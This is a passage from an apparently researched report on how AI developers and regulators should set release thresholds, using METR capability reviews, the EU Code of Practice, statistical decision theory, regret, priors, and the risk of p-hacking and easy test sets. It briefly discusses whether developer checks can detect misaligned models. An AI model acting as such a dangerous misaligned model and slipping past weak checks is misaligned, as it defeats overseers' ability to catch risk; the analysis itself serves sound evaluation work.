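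METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Much of that research depends on judgment, which a computer cannot easily score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that the models still lacked an important skill, but the result depends on what the staff count as useful and how well they elicited the models' abilities.

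### Judging a risk low and ruling it out

People can have good reasons to believe that a model is below a threshold even if no test rules the capability out. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend, mistakes the model made in the tests and some information from Anthropic.

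METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its own conclusion on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

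In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

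That last doubt explains how both judgments can be correct. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model would pass the developer's checks 90% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass 70% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 5% to about 4%. The reviewers can fairly call the risk low both before and after the checks, but the checks add very little support for that conclusion. To rule the danger out, the developer would need checks that a dangerous model would rarely pass.

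The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

### Safety margins in the European Code of Practice

A developer can allow for such uncertainty by acting before the evidence reaches the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires this of the companies that sign it. They must define measurable levels of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, or justify another criterion. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

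Under the Code, the margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk (such as capabilities that improve after the assessment), the assessment (such as weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments) and the safeguards (such as the possibility that people may get around them). The Code thus recognises that capability tests tend to underestimate capabilities, but it leaves the size of the margin to the company.

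Its appendix on model evaluations leaves statistical standards equally open. It requires rigorous tests with internal validity (results that do not come from flaws in the test), external validity and reproducibility. It also requires elicitation good enough to match what people who want to misuse the model could realistically achieve. But it sets no confidence level, sample size or minimum power. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and reach different decisions on the same results, depending on the margins they chose.

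### Three criteria for the same 40 successes

Suppose the company's policy requires added safeguards if the model behind the chat assistant can complete at least 50% of a large pool of expert-level hacking tasks under good elicitation. Testers draw 100 tasks at random from the pool and run the model once on each. The model completes 40 of them.

- Rule-in test: the company adds safeguards only if the lower 95% bound is at least 50%. That takes 59 or more successes, so 40 are too few and the company releases the model without added safeguards.
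- Rule-out test: the company releases the model without added safeguards only if the upper 95% bound is below 50%. That allows at most 41 successes, so the model just passes.
- Rule-out test with a buffer: the company thinks that better elicitation might raise the success rate by up to 15 percentage points. It therefore lowers the threshold from 50% to 35% and requires the upper bound to be below that. This allows at most 26 successes, so the company has to add safeguards.

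The table shows how often a model would go without added safeguards under each criterion.

| Success rate under good elicitation | Success rate under the testers' elicitation | Rule-in test | Rule-out test | Rule-out test with a 15-point buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | over 99.9% | 99% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 35% | over 99.9% | 91% | 4% |
| 60% | 45% | over 99% | 24% | under 0.1% |

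With perfect elicitation, the plain rule-out test clears a model at the threshold only 4% of the time. If the testers' methods lower the model's score by 15 points, the test clears the same model 91% of the time. As with other biases, adding more tasks would make this error more likely. The buffer keeps the error rate below 5% as long as the elicitation error is no more than 15 points.

The buffer also makes it more likely that a model well below the threshold will get the added safeguards. A model that can complete only 30% of the tasks would avoid them just 22% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the testers would need about 550 tasks, or they could improve their elicitation. If they had good evidence that the remaining error was at most 5 points, the lowered threshold would be 45%, and the same model would avoid the safeguards 92% of the time with the original 100 tasks. Testers could get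 such evidence by letting independent experts try to improve on the result with a larger budget and better tools, and recording how far the success rate rises.

The rule-in test is a poor basis for release, because weak elicitation then counts as a reason to go without safeguards. The test is useful when a model has clearly succeeded, as in the Zero Energy runs, because the developer can then add safeguards immediately without needing a precise estimate of the success rate.

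### How large a buffer has to be

A buffer may also have to cover progress between tests. Only one model had completed the institute's weakly defended network by April 2026, but by December two had solved its hardest network. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes.

Some developers set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level for this reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because models should cross the threshold before they become dangerous. But the threshold has little value if the developer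 cannot tell whether its models have crossed it.

METR's figures indicate roughly how far below the dangerous level an early-warning threshold must be. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months. A developer that tests twice a year and wants to act before any model reaches 40 hours would therefore need an early-warning threshold of about 13 hours. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of 5.5, as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could be, the threshold would fall to about 2.3 hours. That is roughly the horizon of GPT-5, a model from 2025, so every leading model since then would have set off the warning. Testing every month would reduce the growth factor from 3.2 to 1.2, but reducing the measurement factor of 5.5 would require longer and harder tasks.

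## Deciding by the costs of error

A buffer below a capability threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer and another more common. A company has to compare how bad each mistake would be to judge whether that trade is worthwhile, or whether 2 harmful cases in 5,000 conversations are few enough. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a general method for this, called statistical decision theory, in the 1940s. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) sets out its parts, which for the chat assistant are as follows.

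- Possible true states: the harm rates that the company thinks the assistant might have.
- Actions: release, withhold, release with added safeguards, or test further.
- A loss function: how bad each action is at each harm rate. Economists often state the net benefit instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.
- A decision rule: an action for every possible test result, such as "release if testers find at most 4 harmful cases in 5,000".

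Wald judged a rule by its average loss over repeated tests, calculated separately for each possible harm rate. A rule that does well at one rate usually does badly at another, so the company also needs a criterion for combining the losses across rates.

### Three criteria and one table

The criteria are easiest to compare without any test data. Suppose the assistant's harm rate is either 0.2 or 3 per 1,000 conversations. An ordinary conversation produces 1 unit of benefit, and each instance of dangerous advice does 1,000 units of harm. The company could also add a filter that refuses 40% of conversations and prevents 75% of the harm. The table gives the results per 1,000 conversations. For example, releasing the assistant without the filter at the lower harm rate produces 1,000 units of benefit and 200 of harm.

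| Action | Net benefit at 0.2 in 1,000 | Net benefit at 3 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 800 | −2,000 | 2,000 |
| Release with filter | 550 | −150 | 250 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 800 |

Under a Bayes rule, the company assigns a probability to each harm rate and picks the action with the highest average net benefit. If it is 90% sure of the lower rate, release averages 520 units, the filter 480 and withholding 0, so it releases the assistant. If it is only 80% sure, the filter is better, averaging 410 units against 240 for release.

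The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case, which here is to withhold the system. It is too cautious for most purposes. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, point out that someone who looks only at the worst possible loss would never approve a new policy, whatever the evidence.

The minimax-regret rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the loss from an action minus the loss from the action that would have been best had the truth been known. If the assistant has the lower rate, withholding it has a regret of 800, because the company gives up 800 units. In this example, the rule picks the filter.

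Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which harm rates are listed. If the higher rate were 10 in 1,000 instead of 3, the filter's largest regret would be 1,900 and the company would withhold the assistant, even if it thought that rate extremely unlikely. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports that critics often object to this approach because the worst cases behind its guarantees can be implausible.

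### The break-even harm rate

If dangerous advice costs K times the benefit of one conversation, the net benefit of releasing the assistant is

net benefit per conversation = 1 − K × harm rate

If one piece of dangerous advice does as much harm as K ordinary conversations do good, the expected net benefit of deployment is zero when the harm rate is 1/K, the break-even rate. A company that sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000 by weighing harms against benefits is therefore treating the harm from one piece of dangerous advice as equal to the benefit of 1,000 ordinary conversations.

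To apply a Bayes rule to the test results, the company needs a prior, a probability distribution for the harm rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected harm rate after x harmful cases in n conversations is (x + 1)/(n + 2). For 2 cases in 5,000 conversations, this is 3/5,002, or about 0.0006.

If K is 1,000, the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units per conversation, so the company should release the assistant. If K is 2,000, the break-even rate is 0.0005 and the expected net benefit is −0.2, so the company should not release it. The decision changes when K is about 1,667.

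When K is 1,000, an assistant that failed the confidence-bound rule passes under this calculation. The confidence-bound rule does not account for what people lose when the company withholds a good assistant.

People will disagree about K, because the harm from dangerous medical advice can range from a wasted trip to the doctor to a death, and the benefit of an ordinary conversation is hard to measure. They may still agree about the decision, since they would release the assistant if they put K well below 1,667 but not if they put it well above. A company could publish the threshold of 1,667 along with its own value of K, which it should choose before it sees the results.

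A harder objection is that the calculation weighs one person's injury against other people's convenience. Users of a medical assistant share in the benefits as well as the risks, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that the attacker used. A company could give harm to outsiders more weight. Alternatively, it could set a limit on that harm that no benefit can override, and weigh harm against benefit only below the limit, but test data cannot show which approach is right.

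### How the earlier rules compare

Regret also lets us compare the rules from earlier sections without a prior. The table shows the largest regret from each kind of mistake, per 1,000 conversations, for a test of 5,000 conversations and K = 1,000.

| Rule | Releases with at most | Largest regret from withholding a good assistant | Largest regret from releasing a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test that presumes harm | 1 case | 360 | 4 |
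| Minimax regret | 4 cases | 80 | 70 |
| Bare comparison with the threshold | 5 cases | 40 | 120 |
| Significance test that presumes safety | 9 cases | 2 | 470 |

Each significance test nearly eliminates one kind of regret but allows a lot of the other. The minimax-regret rule balances the two, and its cut-off of 4 cases happens to match the uniform prior's. At a K of 2,000, however, the uniform prior allows 1 case and minimax regret allows 2, so this assistant would just pass under minimax regret.

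The bare comparison does surprisingly well only because the test is fairly large. With 100 conversations, its largest regret would be about 3,300 instead of 120. Anyone who uses it therefore has to choose the sample size based on how much regret they can accept.

### Losses that rise steeply

So far the loss has risen in proportion to the harm rate, so the decision depends only on the average rate, because the average of 1 − K × rate is 1 − K × the average rate. An average of 0.6 in 1,000 leads to the same decision whether it comes from 5,000 conversations or 5 million.

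Uncertainty matters if the loss rises more steeply. Suppose that a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 would also destroy patients' trust in sound medical advice for years, adding a loss of F units for each conversation the assistant ever holds. With the uniform prior, the probability that the rate is that high is about 12.5%. This nearly equals the p-value from the test that presumes harm, but with another prior it would not. The expected net benefit becomes 0.4 − 0.125 × F, which is negative if F is more than about 3.2. The company should then withhold the assistant, although the average harm rate has not changed.

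The decision also depends on whether the company can reverse it. Suppose that K is 2,000 and that the assistant would hold 10 million conversations. Releasing it for all of them has a negative expected value. But the company could first release it for 100,000 conversations, at an expected net loss of 20,000 units, and continue only if the harm rate was below the break-even rate. If monitoring revealed the rate exactly, the option to continue would be worth about 1.6 million units on average. During the trial, the assistant would be expected to give about 60 people dangerous advice. The trial would not have this advantage if the harm were irreversible on a large scale or if monitoring could not detect it.

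The method is even harder to use when an outcome could be catastrophic. If one failure would do as much harm as a billion conversations do good, the break-even rate is 1 in a billion. With a uniform prior, 5,000 conversations without a failure give an average estimated failure rate of about 1 in 5,000, and the company would need nearly a billion such conversations to reach break-even. A lower estimate would have to come from the prior, so the decision would depend almost entirely on what the company believed before testing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", the states that someone has listed. The calculation therefore leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

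### What another test is worth

More testing is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose K is 1,000, the assistant would hold 10 million conversations, and the company is considering another 5,000 test conversations.

1. Without the second test, the company releases the assistant and expects 0.4 units per conversation.
2. With the uniform prior, it would change its mind only if the second test found 8 or more harmful cases, since 11/10,002 is above the break-even rate.
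3. Given the first result, the chance of that is about 5%.
4. Averaged over all possible results, the second test saves about 0.013 units per future conversation, or 133,000 units in total.

The company should run the test if it costs less than that, including the cost of delay. A delay that prevented about 330,000 conversations would cancel the gain.

If K is 2,000, the company would withhold the assistant if it ran no second test. It would release the assistant if a second test found 0 or 1 harmful cases, which has about a 31% chance of happening. The test is then worth about 875,000 units. Waiting for the result loses no benefits, because people would not have had the assistant anyway.

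Epanomeritakis and Viviano do a similar calculation with minimax regret, which needs no prior. Under their method, a decision-maker adopts a policy if its estimated benefit is far enough above zero, rejects it if the estimate is far enough below, and otherwise pays for another study. The cheaper the second study, the wider the range of results that justify it. Their A-value is the cost at which a second study stops being worthwhile.

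Under this method, the conventional significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors from zero is optimal only if a second study as precise as the first costs about 0.15% of one standard error. For the chat assistant with a K of 1,000, the standard error of the net benefit is about 0.28 units per conversation, or 2.8 million units over 10 million conversations, and 0.15% of that is about 4,000 units. This figure is rough, because the method assumes a normally distributed estimate and the test found only two harmful cases. But it suggests that a company that always waits for significance is treating further evidence as almost free.

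The value of more evidence varies widely. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied their method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median A-value was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000. If a second study cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three programmes. Their cost of waiting leaves out the benefits that people miss in the meantime, which is reasonable for a programme that will run for many years but less so for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

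### Choosing a sample size by regret

Regret can also determine how large the first test should be. Manski and Tetenov studied this for clinical trials in a 2015 working paper, *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, which preceded their 2016 article *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*. They asked how many patients a trial needs to keep the largest regret below a chosen limit when each patient gets one of two treatments and either recovers or does not. The number depends on how doctors will use the results.

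| Largest acceptable regret (percentage points) | Patients per group if doctors choose the treatment with the better average | If they adopt the new treatment only when it is significantly better at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 5 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |

A conventional power calculation gives much larger numbers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes 30,912 patients per group.

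Regret is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes. If two treatments are almost equally good, a small trial often picks the wrong one, but the mistake does little damage. A significance test keeps the old treatment unless the evidence for the new one is strong, which makes some mistakes with large losses more likely. *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments* (Tetenov, 2017) reports that the largest regret of a 5% test is about five times that of choosing the treatment with the better average. Since regret falls with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 25 times as many patients to match it.

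Looking only at power can also hide a trial's largest possible regret. A trial with 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points has a regret of about 2 points if the true difference is 10, because it misses the better treatment 20% of the time. If the true difference is somewhat smaller, the trial misses the better treatment much more often, and the regret can reach 3.4 points.

An AI developer cannot use these sample sizes directly, because a regret of 1 percentage point is 10 in 1,000, ten times the chat assistant's threshold. Suppose the company is choosing between two versions with harm rates around 1 in 1,000 and will accept a regret of 0.1 in 1,000. By a rough calculation, it needs about 5,800 conversations with each version if it picks the one with fewer harmful cases, and about 140,000 with each if it switches only when the new version is significantly better.

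*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the method to a melanoma trial that compared removing the lymph nodes near the tumour with monitoring them by ultrasound. Removal can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, which the paper counts as a loss of one fifth of a survivor's welfare. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of 5 percentage points in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.85 percentage points. By that standard, 244 patients per group would have been enough, but the trial enrolled 971 in one group and 968 in the other.

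Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, concludes that decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for choosing treatments. The main objection to tests is that they limit how often errors happen without accounting for how much harm those errors do. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeat this argument. Another objection is that the theory of testing gives no reason for limiting the probability of a false positive to 5% and that of a false negative to 10% or 20%.

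These arguments are convincing for comparing two treatments that doctors already use, which is the case the melanoma paper addresses. The paper says that trials for approving new drugs may need a different analysis because of legal constraints and the incentives of the firms that run them. Releasing a new AI system looks more like approving a new drug. The small sample sizes also depend on giving equal weight to a harm the company causes and a benefit of the same size that it fails to provide, but a company may have good reason to regard the harm as worse.

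### A defence of tests

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) argue in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* that significance tests have a basis in decision theory. Wald treated testing as a special case of his framework in which each kind of error carries a fixed loss, however large the effect. Under that assumption, using a 5% significance level with 80% power amounts to treating a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative.

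The chat assistant's losses grow with its harm rate, so fixed costs do not suit it. Losses of that kind require a far higher weight to justify a 5% test. Armstrong and colleagues report that the test minimises the largest regret only if losses from wrongly adopting the new treatment count 102.4 times as much as equally large gains forgone. For the assistant, that weight would come on top of the 1,000 units already assigned to each piece of dangerous advice. Such a weight might be defensible, but few companies that use a 5% level would realise they had chosen it.

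Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether the classical defence of tests is satisfactory, and they describe some older views that bear on the question. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected to treating research as a series of decisions, and thought the purpose of statistical methods was to summarise data. Readers with different priors and loss functions can then reach their own decisions. This is a good reason for a company to publish its counts as well as its verdict, though the company still has to decide whether to deploy. A second argument is that a fixed standard changes what developers choose to test. This argument concerns incentives and does not depend on the losses alone.

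### From a loss ratio to a number of clean tests

Kaur uses the costs of error to work out how strong the evidence for release must be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one.

1. A company should release the system if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the cost of an unsafe release, is no more than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the cost of a needless delay.
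2. Dividing both sides by the probability that it is safe and by the cost of an unsafe release gives: odds that it is unsafe ≤ 1/L.
3. Those odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result.
4. The company should therefore release the system if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe before the test, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe has to be 0.01 or lower to justify release. When the safe failure rate is half the unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

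Each harmful case found doubles the likelihood ratio, which raises the number of conversations needed. A company that had found 2 would need about 12,000 conversations in total for an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. The chat assistant's likelihood ratio of 0.33 justifies release at even odds only if L is no more than about 3.

The loss ratio, L, is hard to interpret because it is sensitive to K, the cost of a single harm. In the cost model used above, releasing an assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 costs K × 0.001 − 1 units per conversation, and withholding one with a rate of 0.5 in 1,000 costs 1 − K × 0.0005. The ratio is 0 if K is 1,000, 1 if K is 1,333 and 100 if K is about 1,980, and it rises without limit as K approaches 2,000. The ratio also depends on how long the company would withhold the system. If needless caution delays release by only a tenth of the assistant's working life,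 it costs a tenth as much, and L is ten times as large. A regulator who declares unsafe releases "100 times worse" should therefore also state both harm rates and the length of the delay.

### Disputed priors

The number of clean conversations needed also depends on the prior odds. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an L of 100, someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the system is safe needs about 4,800, while someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is unsafe needs about 13,600.

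A bad prior can lead to bad decisions. The melanoma paper quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be formally rational and still terrible in practice. Manski and Tetenov prefer minimax regret because people rarely agree on a prior.

A company can also use a set of priors and choose the action whose worst average loss across the set is smallest. Suppose a pessimist's prior is equivalent to having seen 6 harmful cases in 2,000 conversations, and an optimist's is equivalent to having seen 1 in 2,000. After the real test, the pessimist expects a harm rate of 8/7,000, or 1.14 in 1,000, and the optimist expects 0.43 in 1,000. With a K of 1,000, the optimist would release the assistant and the pessimist would not. If the company extended the test to 25,000 conversations and found 10 harmful cases in total, their estimates would be 0.59 and 0.41 in 1,000, and both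 would release it.

Savage argued that a group whose members hold different priors might accept a rule of this kind if its worst average loss is small enough that none of them considers it a serious mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the members have to commit before they see the data, because afterwards someone whose prior strongly favors a different decision will want to withdraw. Opocher notes that minimax regret measures a procedure's average performance over many samples, so a low value does not show that the decision from a particular sample is good.

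### When the sampling model is wrong

All these calculations rely on a model of how the test results arose. According to Opocher, the minimax approach usually assumes that the sample comes from the same population to which the policy will apply. If that assumption is false, a loss function does not correct the error. In the earlier example of 500,000 tidy test conversations with 200 harmful cases, a Bayes rule with a K of 1,000 would predict a net benefit of 0.6 units per conversation. At the harm rate of 1.5 in 1,000 among real users, there would instead be a net loss of 0.5 units per conversation.

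Ignoring clustering can also mislead a company. If the 5,000 conversations carry only as much information as 1,350 independent ones, a rough correction divides both the conversations and the harmful cases by 3.7. The average harm rate under the uniform prior then rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 in 1,000, and release no longer has a positive expected value. Much of this increase comes from the uniform prior, which gives high harm rates more weight when there are fewer data.

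Manski's remedy is to judge a decision rule in every state the decision maker considers possible, including those the statistical model leaves out. For the chat assistant, a state would specify both the harm rate in tests and the harm rate in use.

Manski and Tetenov consider a trial that could not enrol some share of the patients whom doctors will later treat, and they assume nothing about how those patients respond. Their method can then guarantee a regret of at most 1 percentage point only if that share is no more than 1%, however large the trial. By the same reasoning, to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in 1,000 for an AI system, the share of conversations that testers could not sample would have to be at most 1 in 10,000. No company could meet that condition, so companies have to assume some limit on how much the untested conversations differ from the tested ones. Kaur likewise points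 out that clean benchmark results place no upper limit on the harm rate in use without an assumption that links the two.

With such a limit, the company can use the calculation again. If the rate in use is at most b higher than the rate in tests, the company can add b to its estimate. With an estimate of 0.6 in 1,000 and a break-even rate of 1 in 1,000, release has a positive expected value as long as b is less than 0.4 in 1,000. If the error instead multiplies the rate, the factor has to be less than about 1.67. Several of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were off by more than that.

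The company could instead assign probabilities to the error. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the rate in use equals the rate in tests and a 30% chance that it is four times as high. The expected rate in use is then 1.9 times the test rate, or 1.14 in 1,000, so the company should withhold the assistant for now. Another 5,000 of the same test conversations would be worth about 0.11 units per future conversation, because they might show that the test rate is very low. Finding out whether the rate in use is equal to the test rate or four times as high would be worth about 0.28 units. The company should therefore be willing to pay more than twice as much for a reliable comparison of tests with real use as for a second test like the first.

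## Tests as public rules, and testing that is repeated

The company that profits from a release usually writes the test, decides which versions to test and chooses which results to report. The strongest case for fixed tests is that they affect which products developers put forward, though they may seem crude next to a rule that weighs the consequences of error.

### Setting the significance level by cost and profit

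Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models approval as a game between a regulator and a developer who knows how good the product is. The regulator first commits to a test. The developer then decides whether to pay for a trial, which costs c, and earns b if the product passes. A developer who cares only about expected profit will stay away if the probability of passing multiplied by b is less than c. To deter every developer with a bad product, the regulator therefore needs

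probability that a bad product passes < c/b

This is a significance test whose null hypothesis is that the product is bad and whose level is the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, calculates this level for new drugs. A final-stage trial cost $119.2 million on average and an approved drug earned about $802 million, so the level is 119.2/802, or 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times the average, which lowers their level to 2.7%. The conventional 5% is therefore stricter than necessary for an average drug but too lenient for one in the top tenth.

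The theory explains why a regulator might limit false approvals before considering anything else. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, argues that good ideas are scarce but the supply of bad ones is almost unlimited, so people would submit many bad products if it paid. A less pessimistic regulator would choose a somewhat looser test, which approves more good products but also a few slightly bad ones.

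Testing an AI system can cost very little compared with the profit from releasing it. Suppose the chat assistant's 5,000 test conversations cost $50,000 and approval is worth $10 million. The deterrent level is then 0.5%. Under the presumption of harm, an assistant exactly at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 has a 4% chance of passing, which is worth $400,000, so its developer would apply. An assistant with twice the permitted rate has a 0.05% chance, which is worth $5,000, so its developer would not apply.

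If the regulator lowered the level to 0.5%, no assistant could pass a test of 5,000 conversations, because an assistant at the threshold has a 0.7% chance of producing no harmful conversations. The regulator could require more conversations, or charge a fee that raises the cost of an attempt above $400,000.

An AI developer may not know its system's harm rate before testing. Tetenov shows that the deterrent test still works in this case, but only under further assumptions about developers' profits and the distribution of the data.

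### Licences that grow with the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the results of a test can depend on the money at stake. In its example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million and applies. If companies apply with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

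They also simplify the standards of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into three rules and calculate what a company could expect to earn by spending $50 million to test a placebo.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If it is worth $10 billion | If it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
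| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The FDA uses more discretion than any of these rules allows, and the third rule is looser than its usual practice. Even so, the table shows that relaxing a standard has a drawback that a calculation for a single drug would leave out.

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a licence that caps the developer's profit according to the evidence. The cap can be set at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis, that the product is bad, is true. The average cap for a bad product is then no more than the developer paid for the trial, so the developer cannot expect to gain.

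Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to developers who can stop testing whenever they like. In one version, the regulator rewards the developer as the evidence reaches a series of milestones. Suppose the milestones are e-values of 20 and 100. A bad product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the first and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching the second. If entry costs $1 million, the regulator could allow $10 million of profit at the first milestone and another $50 million at the second, because a bad product's expected profit would then be at most 10/20 + 50/100 = 1 million dollars, which is no more than the cost of entry. For an AI system, the licence could set a limit on the number of users. The model assumes that the developer pays once on entry and nothing for each further round of data.

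### What a public rule still needs from the sample

*A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (Recht, 2025) gives a broader defence of tests as regulation. Drug companies want to sell drugs and engineers want to ship features, and a test that everyone knows in advance restrains them. On this view, it matters little whether the cut-off is 1.96 standard errors or 2, as long as people agree on the rule before they see the data, can check whether a company followed it, and can campaign to change it.

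This is a good argument for fixing some rule in advance, but not for making that rule a significance test. Recht counts Bayesian decision rules as policies of the same kind. The chat assistant's company could choose its cut-off by weighing the consequences of errors, publish it, and have to follow it.

A clear rule can also be inaccurate. Tetenov assumes that the data are credible and that the regulator knows how they were produced, because deterrence depends on the actual chance that a bad product passes. Suppose an assistant has a harm rate of 2 in 1,000 in use but only 0.4 in 1,000 on its developer's tidy test questions. Testing on those questions raises its chance of passing from 0.05% to 41%, and the value of an attempt from $5,000 to about $4.1 million. A developer with a bad product would then gain more from writing an easy test than from improving the product.

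The rule can work with an imperfect sample. The regulator needs to limit how often bad products pass, and if it knows the maximum bias in the sample, it can do this by reducing the test threshold to allow for that bias. It also helps if someone other than the developer draws the test cases.

### Twenty attempts at one test

A test with a 5% error rate has that rate for one attempt. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, gives the standard calculation for 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses:

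1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A company that tried 20 bad versions of a system would therefore have a 64% chance of at least one false pass. If it reported only the version that passed, an outsider would see a single test at the 5% level.

Looking at the data early has a similar effect. Suppose the chat assistant's testers check after every conversation and stop as soon as the p-value falls to 0.05. An assistant exactly at the threshold would pass about 13% of the time within 10,500 conversations, and it would eventually pass if they kept testing indefinitely. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

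Pre-specification prevents much of this. Before testing, the company records the version, the definition of harm, the number of conversations, the analysis and how many versions it will try. It then has to report every attempt, including the failures.

It can also correct for the number of attempts. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses 0.25%. The Šidák correction, 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/20), gives almost the same level for independent tests. At that level, each version of the assistant would need about 6,000 conversations with no harmful ones to pass.

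Whether a full correction is needed depends partly on what each attempt costs. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) extends Tetenov's argument to a researcher who tests several treatments. If the research costs the same however many treatments it covers, the optimal rule is the full Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of treatments, no correction is needed, because the researcher pays for every extra chance of a false pass. Drug trials fall between these two cases. Where a single test would use a 5% level, Viviano and colleagues calculate a level of 3.2% each for two tests, compared with 2.5% under Bonferroni. An AI developer who already has a test set and an automated judge can try another version cheaply, so something close to the full correction seems right.

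Rubin argues that repeated testing doesn't always inflate the error rate. The 5% still applies to a claim about version 13 alone, because there was only one chance to wrongly reject the null hypothesis about that version. That may be fair for the individual claim, but a regulator needs to know how often the whole procedure releases a bad product, which depends on the other 19 attempts too.

Rubin also notes that no correction is needed if a system has to pass every test. An assistant that must pass separate tests for 20 harms has only one way to succeed. The problem is instead that good assistants will often fail. One with an 80% chance of passing each independent test would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time.

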